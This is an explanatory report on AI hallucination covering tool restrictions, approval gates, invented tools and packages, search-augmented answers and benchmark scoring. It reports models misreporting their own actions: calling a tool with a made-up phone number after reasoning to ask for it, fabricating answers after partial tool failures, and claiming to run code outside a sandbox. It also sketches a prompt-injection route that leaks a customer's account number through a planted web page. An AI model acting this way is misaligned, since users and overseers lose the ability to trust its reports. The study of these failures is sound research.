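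A cap instead limits the size of each payment. With a cap of $1,000, 20 wrong payments can send out at most $20,000, however badly the assistant misreads the invoices. That limit may be all a company needs to stay solvent. But if the assistant reads a $450 bill as $540, the wrong payment still goes through because it is below the cap.

Invoices above the cap will go to staff instead. If 30% of invoices exceed the cap and errors are spread evenly, there will still be 20 errors, with about 6 reaching staff in memos and about 14 going out as payments. The program also compares the cap with the amount the assistant read, which may not be the amount on the invoice. If the assistant misreads a $9,000 bill as $900, the payment passes the check and the supplier is underpaid by $8,100.

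A memo with errors can cause trouble even if nobody reads it. If accounting software imports the memo's amounts every night, the 20 errors enter the ledger, then the cash forecast and the tax return. The assistant's restrictions don't apply to the accounting software, which treats the memo as data.

### When a false belief becomes a permitted call

In the invoice example, the assistant makes a false statement and then acts on it through a tool it is allowed to use. *StateAlign* (Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this pattern in Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, using pairs of situations that differed in a single condition. In some situations, the user had left out a value that the tool required, so the model should have asked for it. The model identified the missing value in its written reasoning in 95% of responses, but asked the user for it in only 65%.

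In one response, the user wanted to set up two-factor authentication but had given no phone number. The model's written reasoning ended with a decision to ask for the number, but the model then called the tool with one it had made up. An allowlist would have allowed the call, since the tool existed and the number had the right format. A supervisor who read only the reasoning would have expected the model to ask the user for the number.

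Wrong values are also harder for an agent to recover from than wrong tools. In *More Vulnerable than You Think*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) inserted a faulty call into partly finished tasks and measured how often agents still completed them. The larger of two Qwen2.5 models completed 73.1% of tasks with or without a wrong tool inserted, but a wrong parameter value cut its completion rate from 62.7% to 49.7%. The smaller model lost about as much from a wrong value, so size didn't help. GPT-4o lost only about two percentage points in either case, and all the models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current agents.

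A likely reason for the difference is that calling the wrong tool tends to return something obviously useless, whereas passing a wrong value returns a normal-looking answer to the wrong question. Xiong and colleagues observe that agents generally trusted these answers and carried on. This limits how much tool restrictions can help, because checks on names and formats mainly catch calls that would have produced an error message anyway.

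The way a tool fails also affects what the model writes next. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) deliberately made tools fail in 2,100 runs with four agents. Between 6% and 26% of runs ended with a wrong answer stated as fact. The type of failure mattered more than the model. When a tool refused outright, agents mostly reported that they had failed, but when it returned only part of the data, up to 38% of runs ended in fabrication.

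Kaynar and colleagues tested faults, but their findings probably apply to security policies too. If an assistant is allowed to see only some of a company's invoices, a tool that silently leaves out the rest can lead the model to state a wrong total confidently. If the tool instead returns "access denied" for the missing invoices, the model has grounds to report that the total is incomplete.

### Inventing tools that are not there

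The strictest restriction is to give a model no tools at all. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests what models write in that situation, using a benchmark called *SimpleToolHalluBench*. The researchers selected 296 tools and, for each, generated requests that require it. They checked by hand that a model couldn't answer the requests from general knowledge.

In one setting, the user asks for a tool by name, such as one that looks up restaurant addresses, but the model has no tools. In the other, the user describes a task and the model has only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The correct response in both is to say that the necessary tool is missing. Another language model flags responses that instead invent a tool and its output or misuse the irrelevant one. The hallucination rate is the share of responses flagged in each setting.

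Yin and colleagues tested whether training a model to reason makes this worse. They ran the kind of controlled comparison that was missing for o3. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. One version had to write out its reasoning before each tool call, and the other called tools directly. The data, the reward and the other settings were the same.

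| Version of the model | No tool available | Only an irrelevant tool | Score on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason, then call tools | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

Even before this training, the model fabricated information in about a third of its responses when it had no tools. A security review would find nothing wrong with such a system because it can't execute anything, but a user who asked for an address would often get an invented one.

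Reasoning training made the problem far worse, even when the training did not involve tools. The rates also rose when Yin and colleagues trained the model on school mathematics problems. But the comparison does not fully isolate reasoning. The version that reasoned also scored much higher on tool tasks, 0.45 against 0.28, so it may have invented more tools because it had learned the habit of using them more thoroughly. The paper describes reasoning as "most closely associated" with the increase, and the evidence does not support a much stronger claim.

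The effect is also much weaker in some models. Turning on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode raised its hallucination rate from 4.1% to 5.4% when no tool was available, a difference of only about four responses out of 296. The increase was much larger when the model had an irrelevant tool, from 36.2% to 56.8%.

The absolute rates can differ widely between experiments. Lu and colleagues ran the same benchmark on Qwen3-8B and reported 59.8% with no tool available, more than ten times the original figure. Different prompts, settings or judges might explain the gap. The benchmark is useful for comparing versions of a model within one experiment, but a rate from it shouldn't be quoted as a property of the model.

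Yin and colleagues tried two fixes, with limited success. When no tool was available, instructing the model not to use tools it hadn't been given lowered its hallucination rate only from 90.2% to 87.5%. They also trained the model on pairs of answers, one honest and one fabricated, to prefer the honest one. This lowered the rate to 55.8%, but the model's score on tool tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34. They conclude that reducing hallucination "unavoidably degrades utility".

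Training a model to recognize when to ask the user, look something up or decline can reduce hallucination even when no tool is available. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on situations where one of these was sometimes the right step. Its accuracy on a separate test of multi-step tool use rose from 45.5% to 55.2%, and its hallucination rate with no tool available fell slightly, from 59.8% to 56.1%. The hallucination rate of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B fell much further, from 72.6% to 15.7%, and its accuracy also improved. When the researchers rewarded Qwen3-8B only for correct steps on the original data, without the added situations, its hallucination rate rose to 63.3%.

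Kaynar and colleagues found that removing written reasoning from their agents raised fabrication after tool failures by 8.3 percentage points, an effect in the opposite direction from *The Reasoning Trap*. The two findings are compatible because *The Reasoning Trap* concerns how developers train a model, while Kaynar and colleagues tested whether it writes out its reasoning when it runs. Plausibly, reasoning helps an agent notice bad data, while training that seldom rewards "I can't do this" teaches it to produce a result regardless. Kalai and colleagues similarly criticize tests that give no credit for "I don't know".

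### Permitted calls with risky text

A model may respect a tool's limits and still describe its action falsely. In *HALLPERM*, Alam, Ahad and colleagues (2026) examined models' tool calls separately from the accompanying text. They designed six tools, five of which had hidden parameters that could cause harm. For example, the code-running tool's documentation mentioned only the code, but the server would also have accepted a parameter that switched off the sandbox. The requests called for these hidden abilities. They tested 16 models on the 6 tools, with 4 phrasings of each request and 2 sets of developer instructions, for a total of 768 instances.

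The models submitted a risky undocumented parameter in 0.78% of instances, or about six calls, all from three small open models. The eight commercial models never did, but they used their providers' own tool-calling interfaces, which on Iyer's evidence may suppress undocumented arguments. The interfaces may therefore partly explain the low rate.

However, Alam and colleagues classified the text as expressing risky intent, such as a claim to be bypassing a restriction, in 65.95% of instances. In one case, a user asked a model to run code outside the sandbox. The model made an ordinary call with only the documented parameter, but wrote that the code would run outside the sandbox with direct access to the file system. On a real server, the restriction would have kept the code inside the sandbox, but the user would have believed that it ran outside.

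That claim is a hallucination, but 65.95% is not a hallucination rate. The researchers searched for phrases such as "admin access" and "bypass", then had a language model judge the responses that contained one. Many requests explicitly asked for the forbidden act, so a response could be flagged for agreeing to it without making a false factual claim. A false statement about something harmless would not be counted. The tools also had no working server behind them, so nobody could compare the responses with what a call actually did.

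The models received developer instructions either to try their best even if the tool lacked the required ability or to use only documented parameters. Under the stricter instructions, the rate of undocumented parameters fell from 0.93% to 0.60%, but this is a difference of only a few calls, because only about six calls in the whole study had undocumented parameters. Risky text rose slightly, from 64.6% to 67.3%. The experiment gives no reason to think that stricter instructions about parameters make the accompanying text safer.

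### Invented software packages

Invented package names are the clearest case of false text that another program can execute, because attackers can register those names for their own malicious code. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) measured how often models invent them, repeating a study of 2024 models by Spracklen and colleagues. Churilov gave five models from late 2025 and early 2026 the same programming questions and collected 199,840 answers in Python and JavaScript. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions were invented, and 2.2% to 3.4% of answers contained at least one invented name. In the earlier study, an average of 5.2% of mentions were invented for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The one open model in the new study, DeepSeek V3.2, was no worse than the commercial models.

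These rates are lower than those in earlier versions of Churilov's paper, which used outdated lists of packages. They also counted some correct code as wrong, because a Python package can have one name for installation and another inside a program. For the latest version, Churilov checked each name against the live registries, the public catalogues from which developers install packages. The models tested are smaller or older than today's best, and Churilov did not test agents that can look names up.

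All five models invented 104 names in common, so an attacker who registered one of these could reach users of several companies' assistants. People registered only 25 of 2,282 invented names within about six months. At least one of those packages contained malware, though some registrations may have been defensive. The models also suggested the names of 23 packages that had carried malware and that the registries had since removed.

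An existence check still catches most of these names, but it misses any that somebody has registered, and some models produce many of those. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the names invented by small models running on a user's own computer were already in the Python registry, as low-quality placeholders or lookalikes. Its detector therefore adds a second layer to the existence check. When a name looks suspicious, the system has the model try again or passes the request to another model. It produced code free of invented packages for 76% of 300 prompts, but some prompts were designed to bait the models, so this is not an estimate for everyday programming.

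An approved list blocks such packages, a sandbox limits the damage if a bad one gets through, and a database of known malware would flag many names with a bad history. None of these controls corrects the assistant's answer. The developer still has code that depends on an unavailable package and has to find out what the assistant should have recommended.

### Is it enough to gate every consequential action?

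A defender of tool restrictions can accept all of this and still argue that requiring human approval is sufficient, because a false statement does harm only when it leads to an action such as a payment, a prescription or an installation. On this view, if a person has to approve every consequential action, every harmful error is subject to review before it takes effect, and a company need not care how many harmless falsehoods its model produces.

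This argument is correct for some actions, but it assumes that the approver can recognise a wrong action, and often the approver's information comes from the model. Suppose the assistant misreads a $4,500 invoice as $5,400. The approval screen shows a payment of $5,400, along with the assistant's note that the invoice total is $5,400. Both figures come from the same misreading, so an approver who compares them will not find the error.

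*Mata v. Avianca* had a gate of this kind. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in the federal court that heard the case, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief. LoDuca did not read the cited decisions and relied on Schwartz, who had relied on ChatGPT. When Schwartz doubted one of the cases, he asked ChatGPT about it. Neither lawyer consulted an independent source before the filing.

A better approval screen would show the original invoice next to the exact arguments of the call, and the surrounding program would build the screen without any summary from the model. The approver could then spot the error, though how often people do so in practice has to be measured. At two minutes per invoice, checking 1,000 of them would also take more than 33 hours, which may be most of the time the assistant was supposed to save.

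The defender could extend the gate further and require a check on every memo, brief or recommendation that anyone might act on, which would cover the lawyer's filing and the 20 false memos. But the gate would then be a check on whether the model's statements are true rather than a restriction on tools, and it would be just as necessary for a model with no tools.

So whether approval is enough depends on whether the approver can see the error in the call itself. A person who asked an assistant to clear a project cache can see that a command to delete the whole drive is wrong, and refuse it. But if a regular supplier's invoice is for $4,500 and the assistant asks to pay $5,400, the approver can't tell from the request that the amount is wrong.

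## Does giving a model search reduce its errors?

Search usually reduces factual errors, and it removes most of them on short questions with one findable answer. It helps less when a model has to report what a long document says, and it doesn't correct faulty reasoning. It also adds text from strangers to the model's input, some of it false and some written to mislead.

### From query to citation

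Search is a form of retrieval, in which a program looks up documents and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The documents can come from the open web or a private collection, such as a company's contracts. The process has four steps, and each can fail.

The model first writes one or more search queries. Press Gazette's *AI answer engines bypass local news outlets going straight to official sources* describes a study of questions about British towns by Searchable, a company that helps websites appear in chatbot answers. ChatGPT's searches for each question returned information from about 12 websites on average, and the answer used four. A query fails if it finds nothing relevant. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, an audit of six chatbots, found that nine of the ten websites they cited most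 were mainly in English, although five of the six BBC regional services in the audit publish in other languages. If the best report on a flood in Bihar is in Hindi, the search may miss it, and the model then has to guess or abstain, as it would without search.

Second, the search returns passages, which can be incomplete. The program often cuts long documents into pieces and passes on only those that best match the query, so an exception stated elsewhere in the document can get lost. The source itself can also be unreliable. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London over the city's priorities. One Gemini model correctly replied that there were no such reports, but then claimed that the King had intervened in London's affairs. It cited the kind of fake news articles that Full Fact often debunks.

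Third, the model writes an answer, and it can misread a good source. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives an example involving SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions described earlier. A model claimed that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the right paper, but that paper specifies that the answers should not change over time.

Fourth, the model attaches a citation, which may not support the sentence next to it. This can happen even when the sentence is true, for instance if the model drew the fact from its training data and then linked to a page that only covers the same topic. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, so few readers will notice the mismatch.

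A better search engine can find more relevant and more reliable pages, but it can't make the model read them correctly.

### The same questions with and without search

HalluHard is especially informative because Fan and colleagues ran the same models on the same opening questions with and without search. They prepared 950 questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Each question starts a conversation in which a second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, one after each of the tested model's first two answers. The researchers instruct the tested model to cite a source for each factual claim.

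The benchmark is designed to be difficult. Half of the research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations, which a model is less likely to have learned well. The medical questions are based on published clinical guidelines.

A language model also judges the answers. It extracts individual claims from an answer, searches for the cited source and opens the full text, including PDF files. It then checks whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination, and the hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that fail. Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the judge instead reads the whole answer and looks for invented packages, imports or functions. An answer fails if it contains any of these, and the hallucination rate is the share of answers that fail.

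To save money, the researchers used only 100 of the 250 questions in each of the first three subjects and checked at most five claims per answer. The results therefore come from 500 conversations, with 600 programming answers and at most 1,500 claims in each of those three subjects.

| Hallucination rate | Opus 4.5, no search | Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, search |
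|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average error rate, almost entirely by lowering its rates in research and medicine. Two rates rose slightly, GPT-5.2's in law and Opus's in programming. These increases amount to about 30 claims and 20 answers, small enough to be chance, so they are weak evidence that search did harm. But they do show that search doesn't reliably reduce errors in every subject.

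Search was much better at preventing invented references than false descriptions of real ones. On the research questions, the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4% with search, but the share that the judge could not find support for in the cited source fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Opus's share of unsupported claims fell more, from 83.9% to 29.5%.

Fan and colleagues suggest that these errors occurred because the models could not open PDFs from their search results, although the judge could. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs. GPT-5.2 tended to find research papers, whereas Opus cited more encyclopedic sources. If this explanation is right, a tool that reads PDFs would prevent many of the errors without any change to the model.

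Invented sources carried over into later text, as wrong steps in a calculation do. In the research conversations, about 4% to 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer appeared again in later answers, depending on the model.

Models do not always recognise when they need to look something up. In a separate test with 350 short questions, they were more likely to abstain when a painting or paper was made up than when it was real but obscure. Fan and colleagues think obscure items leave just enough trace in the training data to prompt a guess. Many chatbots let the model decide whether to search, so they may skip the search on the questions where it would help most.

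### How much of the improvement is real

The 30% figure for Opus comes from a strict judge and is not an everyday error rate. A claim fails if the source supports only part of it, and in law a wrong year or page number is enough, even if the case exists and supports the rest of the claim. The judge also makes mistakes. Two postgraduate students checked whether sources supported more than 120 claims from ten research answers. The judge matched their agreed verdict 87.9% of the time, and the students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

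The comparison also favours search because the instructions require citations, and a model without search has to produce them from memory, which language models are known to do badly. Someone who asks a question without requesting sources would probably see a smaller benefit than the drop from 60% to 30%. Both models date from late 2025, and Fan and colleagues found that newer and larger models generally hallucinate less, so current rates may well be lower.

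Even with these qualifications, the result matters for security. Suppose a hospital switches off its assistant's web access because hostile pages might contain hidden instructions. On HalluHard's medical questions, doing this would raise Opus's unsupported claims from about 29 per hundred to about 86. The system would look safer because the security team would see fewer attacks, but it would give clinicians worse answers. The hospital could avoid much of this loss by supplying the guidelines from its own collection.

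### Legal research products

Most of HalluHard's legal questions come from *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), for which Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested commercial tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in 2024. These tools search a curated legal database before they answer, and the vendors had promoted this as a way to avoid invented citations.

The researchers asked each tool more than 200 legal questions and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was incorrect or cited a source that did not support it. Depending on the product, 17% to 33% of answers were hallucinations, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without a legal database. Retrieval reduced hallucinations, but by much less than vendors implied in their marketing.

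These percentages can't be compared directly with HalluHard's, because they are percentages of answers rather than of claims. If an answer contains six independent claims and each has a 5% chance of being wrong, the answer has about a 26% chance of containing an error. The products have also changed since 2024, so the study is now more useful for its explanation of what goes wrong than for its rates.

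The database contained real law, but a passage can match a query closely and still be the wrong authority. For example, LexisNexis's tool presented the "undue burden" test for abortion laws as current, although the US Supreme Court had overruled it in 2022. The old decisions use exactly the words in the question, so a search that ranks passages by similarity will find them. Establishing that they no longer apply takes a further step.

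### Short facts and Google's AI Overviews

Search works best on questions with one short, stable answer. Without search, GPT-5 answered 49% of SimpleQA correctly in the test by Kalai and colleagues. Fan and colleagues cite 95.1% for GPT-5 with reasoning and search. The settings differ, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to anything other than search. About 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are thought to be wrong, so 95% is close to what a model would score if all its answers were correct.

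The New York Times commissioned a similar test of AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google displays above its search results. Oumi, an AI start-up, ran 4,326 Google searches based on SimpleQA and had a language model grade the summaries. Ortiz, in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, reports that 85% were accurate in October, when Google used Gemini 2, and 91% in February, after the upgrade to Gemini 3.

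Google objected that the benchmark contains errors, that one AI was grading another, and that the questions don't resemble what people search for. Errors in the benchmark could explain part of the result, but not all of it. A 9% error rate means about 390 answers were marked wrong, and if 3% of the reference answers are wrong, they could account for at most about 130 of those. The grader's mistakes could have made the measured error rate too high or too low.

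Google's third objection is stronger. OpenAI built SimpleQA from questions that had made GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o hallucinate, which makes it harder than ordinary use. But each question also had to have a single undisputed answer, so the test is easier than a question about symptoms or a tenancy dispute. The 91% accuracy on SimpleQA therefore doesn't apply to Google's traffic. The Times nevertheless estimated tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. That roughly matches 9% of five trillion searches a year, but this calculation assumes that every search produces an Overview, and many don't.

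Google's own factuality benchmark also indicates that search tools help. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* notes that Google's model ranks first on the benchmark, and it calls for independent replication.

### News answers

News is harder because the right answer changes and the sources disagree. In a 2025 study coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity news questions in 14 languages, then assessed the responses (Tech Brew, *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems*, 2025).

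The EBU's report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, found at least one significant issue of any kind in 45% of responses. Sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, were the most common and affected 31% of responses, while major accuracy problems affected 20%. The German broadcaster DW found a similar gap in its own part of the study, with significant issues in 53% of answers and specific issues with accuracy in 29%. Press reports often misdescribed the headline 45% figure. For example, TechSpot's *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong* presents it as the share of responses that contain errors.

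Poor sourcing matters because readers can't check a claim they can't trace. But someone who hears that chatbots get the news wrong nearly half the time will think false answers are about twice as common as they are. The assessors also worked for the broadcasters whose journalism the assistants were using, so they know the stories well but have a commercial interest in showing that chatbots handle news badly.

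Some of the false answers were out of date. DW's examples include naming Olaf Scholz as German chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz replaced him, and Jens Stoltenberg as NATO secretary general after Mark Rutte took over. Any current news page would have had the right name. The assistant either didn't search, found old pages, or relied on its training instead of what it found. The study didn't test the assistants without search, so it measures the errors that remain in these products, but not how many search prevented.

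Full Fact found the same kind of error a year later. For its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact checkers asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. They scored the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions. According to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, the test began in mid-July 2026 and covered ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok.

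Full Fact describes the results as mixed overall. Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But on 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave the weekly payment to asylum seekers as £8.86, although it had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. Several models also presented rules for one part of the UK as if they applied to all of it.

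Asking the same questions on different days is the most useful feature of the design. England last won a major football tournament in 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. When Full Fact asked for the year of the last win, several models answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. A test that asked each question once would have marked such a model right or wrong depending on the day. The study has only 22 questions, all about the UK, so it is better for identifying kinds of error than for estimating how common they are.

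### Correct subtraction, wrong dates

One of Full Fact's questions was how many migrants had arrived in the UK by small boat in the first half of 2026. Most models gave correct figures, but on 4 August Gemini answered 12,210. TRT Haber explains how the fact checkers reconstructed the number. The total for the year up to and including 1 August was 14,526, and 2,316 people had arrived in July, so

14,526 − 2,316 = 12,210

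Both figures and the subtraction are correct, but the total includes arrivals on 1 August. Gemini subtracted only July's arrivals, so its answer for the first half of the year also counts that day.

Both figures were only days old, so the model must have retrieved them rather than learned them in training. Every number was genuine and current. The mistake was an assumption about which dates the total covered, and neither the search results nor a check of each figure against its source would have revealed it.

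Retrieval can sometimes make a calculation unnecessary. If Gemini had found an official total for January to June, it could have copied that figure. Full Fact criticised models for working out their own numbers instead of citing official statistics. But many questions, like the patient's dose, have no published answer.

### Accuracy and exposure

A model without search can't read either a false page or a correction published this morning. Full Fact recorded both effects in the separate trial that produced the false claim about the King. From February 2026, it asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models about viral claims just before it published its own fact checks, and again afterwards.

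In five months, it identified 39 major errors. Three of the models said that a fake picture of a Ryanair plane window was real, and all three corrected themselves after the fact check appeared. But two Gemini models continued to describe a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission as genuine. Grok corrected an invented quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, and then claimed that he was not the mayor.

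Full Fact did not report how many answers in the trial were right, so the 39 errors can't be used to calculate an error rate. Many of the questions also concerned pictures and videos, which a model can misinterpret. Google replied that the Gemini models were out of date and accessed through a developer channel, and OpenAI said that the test did not represent the usual ChatGPT experience. Despite these limits, the timing of the corrections is good evidence that what the models could find online affected their answers. Breaking news is therefore dangerous, because a false claim is usually online before anyone has debunked it.

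NewsGuard, a US company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests chatbots on false claims spreading online. Its August 2025 audit found that the ten leading chatbots repeated false information in about one answer in three (Desmarais, 2025, *Which AI chatbot spews the most false information?*). According to NewsGuard, the rate had been 18% a year earlier, when the chatbots declined to answer 31% of the time. By August 2025 they always answered. NewsGuard attributed the change to web search, which let the chatbots answer questions about recent events but also led them to unreliable sites.

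| NewsGuard audit | Repeated the false claim | Declined to answer | Debunked the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

Both true and false answers became more common because the refusals disappeared. That fits NewsGuard's explanation, but the models changed in many other ways during the year, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of search. Some of NewsGuard's prompts are also designed to elicit the falsehood, so the rates of false answers are higher than an ordinary user would see. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported a rate of more than 28% for 11 chatbots in January 2026.

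Controlling what a model can find is one way to keep the benefit of search while reducing its exposure to bad sources. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* found that models were still not good fact checkers when given reasoning and web search. The researchers then gave the models summaries of articles from PolitiFact, a US fact-checking site. The best macro F1 score, which averages performance across the possible verdicts on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.90, compared with 0.27 without the summaries. This is close to a best case, because the model only needs to find and repeat the verdict if PolitiFact has already checked a claim, and a curated collection can't help with a claim that nobody has checked.

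Limiting search to approved sources also reduces the risk of prompt injection, because an attacker has to get text into one of those sources before the model will process it. But an assistant limited to 50 approved websites will find fewer relevant pages, and it may guess when the answer is on a site outside the list. The limit works best for subjects with a few authoritative publishers, such as drug doses or tax rates, and worst for news.

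If an assistant has to search the open web, it is safest to keep private data out of that session, because search queries send text out as well as bringing text in. For example, if the assistant has a customer's file open, an attacker could plant instructions on a web page to fetch an address containing the customer's account number, then read the number in the server's records. Without the file, the assistant can't leak the number, though it can still repeat a falsehood from the page.

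## How are errors measured, and does better evaluation reduce them?

Percentages from different hallucination tests usually can't be compared, because the tests divide by different totals. HalluHard's rate is a share of checked claims, for example, while the rate for the legal research products was a share of answers. The choice of total can reverse the ranking of two models. Developers train for the scores that customers compare, so this choice also affects the models. Newer models invent fewer facts than older ones on several tests, but the evidence that better tests caused the improvement is much weaker.

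### Five scores from the same answers

Suppose two models take the same 100-question test. Model A gets 60 right and 30 wrong, and says "I don't know" to 10. Model B gets 50 right and 10 wrong, and says "I don't know" to 40.

| Measure | Calculation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right ÷ all questions | 60% | 50% |
| Share of all questions answered wrongly | wrong ÷ all questions | 30% | 10% |
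| Share of attempted answers that are wrong | wrong ÷ (right + wrong) | 33% | 17% |
| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | wrong ÷ (wrong + abstained) | 75% | 20% |
| Net score | right − wrong, per 100 questions | 30 | 40 |

Model A is more accurate than Model B but does worse on every other measure. A company that wants to know how many false statements it will send to customers needs the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly. A customer who already has an answer needs the share of attempted answers that are wrong, which is one in three for A and one in six for B.

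In AA-Omniscience, a widely used test of factual recall, the hallucination rate is how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining, counting only the questions it didn't get right. A rate of 75% therefore doesn't mean that three quarters of a model's answers are false.

A model that always abstains has a hallucination rate of 0 ÷ 100, or zero, which is the best possible score even though the model answers nothing. The rate can also get worse when a model improves. If B learned the answers to 20 of the questions it used to leave blank, it would have 70 right, 10 wrong and 20 abstentions. Its rate would rise from 20% to 33%, even though it made no more false statements than before.

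The rate is still useful alongside accuracy, because together they give the share of all questions answered wrongly:

wrong ÷ all questions = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

For model A this is 0.75 × 0.40, or 30%.

### AA-Omniscience

The test comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares language models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes how a program generated 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The program drew on authoritative sources and dropped questions that were ambiguous or too easy for current models. The model being tested has no search or other tools and is told to answer only if it is confident.

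Another language model then grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, the correct answer to a question about the heat content of coal coke, to one decimal place, is 24.8 million British thermal units per short ton. An answer of 25 is partially correct and 28.0 is incorrect. Partially correct answers count in the denominator of the hallucination rate, but not as hallucinations.

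Only three of the 36 models at launch had a net score above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A model that abstained from every question would have come fourth, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. They add that no real model came close to abstaining that often, since every model attempted at least 42% of the questions.

The launch results also show how the hallucination rate can mislead. GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, while the much smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a rate of 26%. Jackson and colleagues class Haiku among the models with less knowledge but higher reliability. By the formula above, GPT-5 answered about 49% of all questions wrongly and Haiku about 22%. But GPT-5 also answered far more questions correctly, so when either model gave an answer, it was wrong roughly half the time. Haiku declined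 to answer more often, which protects users who would otherwise have received a guess but does little to help those who have received an answer decide whether to trust it.

In the current edition of Artificial Analysis' benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score at 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy. Readers can estimate most of the unpublished figures from the published ones if they ignore partial answers in the totals and allow for rounding.

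| Model | Accuracy | All questions answered wrongly | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | at most about 48% | 2% to 4% | 4% | at most 46 |

Argon is not in the top three on net score, which puts an upper limit on what its accuracy could be. Fable gets about 9 more questions right per 100 than Carbon, but also about 17 more wrong. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. Someone brainstorming names for a research topic may prefer Fable, while someone looking up a filing deadline should prefer Carbon.

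Carbon's 54 is not directly comparable with the 4.8 that led the table in 2025, because the two editions are different tests. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. The company removed questions that had become too easy to show differences between models, along with 600 that it had published. It also added new questions and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong.

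Removing easy questions that a model got right lowers its net score and accuracy but doesn't change its hallucination rate. If 20 of the questions that model A got right are removed, it has 40 right and 30 wrong out of 80. Its net score falls from 30 to 12.5 and its accuracy from 60% to 50%, but its hallucination rate is still 30 ÷ 40, or 75%. Artificial Analysis notes that most models score lower on the new edition because easy questions were removed. The rise from 4.8 to 54 therefore probably understates how much the leading models have improved, though the two scores aren't enough to calculate the size of the improvement.

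### Errors in the test

Wrong reference answers matter more as models get better. Carbon is marked wrong on about 5 questions in 100. If 2% of the reference answers were false and Carbon answered those questions correctly, two of its five apparent hallucinations would be errors in the test. For a model marked wrong on 50 questions in 100, the same errors would account for only two of the 50. SimpleQA already has this problem at the scores models reach with search.

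The grader can also make mistakes. For the first edition, Jackson and colleagues compared several models with human graders and chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed most often with the humans. The current grader is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Both companies also have models on the leaderboard, so a grader could score its own company's models too generously. This risk is fairly small when the grader compares "28.0" with "24.8". It is greater for essays and reports. Artificial Analysis uses judges from three companies in its test of office work to reduce this bias.

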